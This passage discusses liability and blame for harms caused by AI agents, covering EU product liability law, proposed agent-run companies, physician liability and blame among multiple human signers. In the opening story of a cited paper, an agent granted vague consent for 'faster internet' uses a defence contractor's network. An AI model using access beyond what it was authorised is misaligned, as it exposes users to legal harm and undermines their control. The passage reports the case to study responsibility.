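The AI Act is meant to prevent harm and doesn't compensate victims. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In some cases, it lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so it wouldn't repay a company whose AI agent paid a bill twice. The Commission also proposed a directive to help victims prove that someone was at fault for harm involving AI, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

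*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. The company would hold its own property, and its actions would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. Someone harmed by its agents could sue the company, and its owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. But owners might leave the company too poor to pay for serious damage, unless the law required it to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money.

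The paper's opening story shows why the condition about averting harm matters. An agent offers to improve a user's slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes" after seeing only a promise of faster internet. Months later, the FBI arrives because the agents had used a defence contractor's network.

Madeira and colleagues would divide responsibility in psychiatry among developers, institutions and clinicians, according to what each controlled and could have prevented. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants stronger protection for doctors. The association has asked for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and others that require the use of a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. These proposals serve the association's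 own members, but the second would also be sensible for employees whose company requires them to work with an AI agent.

A court or employer deciding whether a signer was negligent could use a distinction from *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). The paper considers it plausibly negligent to follow a system without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it, but treats errors caused by an unreasonable workload as a separate problem. A fair investigation would therefore need to establish how many requests the signer had that day and whether they could easily have checked the original invoice, as well as whose key approved the payment.

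### One signer or many

Adding signers could make it less likely that one person is blamed too much, but it could also spread blame so widely that nobody answers for the harm. The Horizon convictions and the experiments by Beckers and Nyilasy are evidence that one person can get too much blame, but none of them involved several people signing for the same action.

There is less evidence on how blame spreads among several signers. After the robo-signing scandal, the penalties fell mostly on companies rather than signers. Meier found that blame for one party reduces blame for another, which suggests that each additional signer might reduce the blame on the others, but those studies concerned a human and a machine. Courts can divide blame according to what each signer did, as the court did in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* by imposing unequal fines. Free-riding among signers is a separate problem because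 it affects how carefully they check beforehand.

Both problems can occur in the same case. Many people at the Post Office and Fujitsu worked on Horizon, its helpline and the prosecutions, and each handled only part of the problem. But the sub-postmaster who had signed the branch account was the one obvious person to blame for it.

Researchers could study both problems by adapting Nyilasy's bank scenario. They could vary whether one, two or five people signed the faulty decision, and whether participants saw the approval screen and the signers' workload. If the total blame fell as the number of signers rose, that would be evidence that responsibility was disappearing. Evidence of a crumple zone would be that participants blamed a single signer as much when the screen was unreadable as when it was clear.
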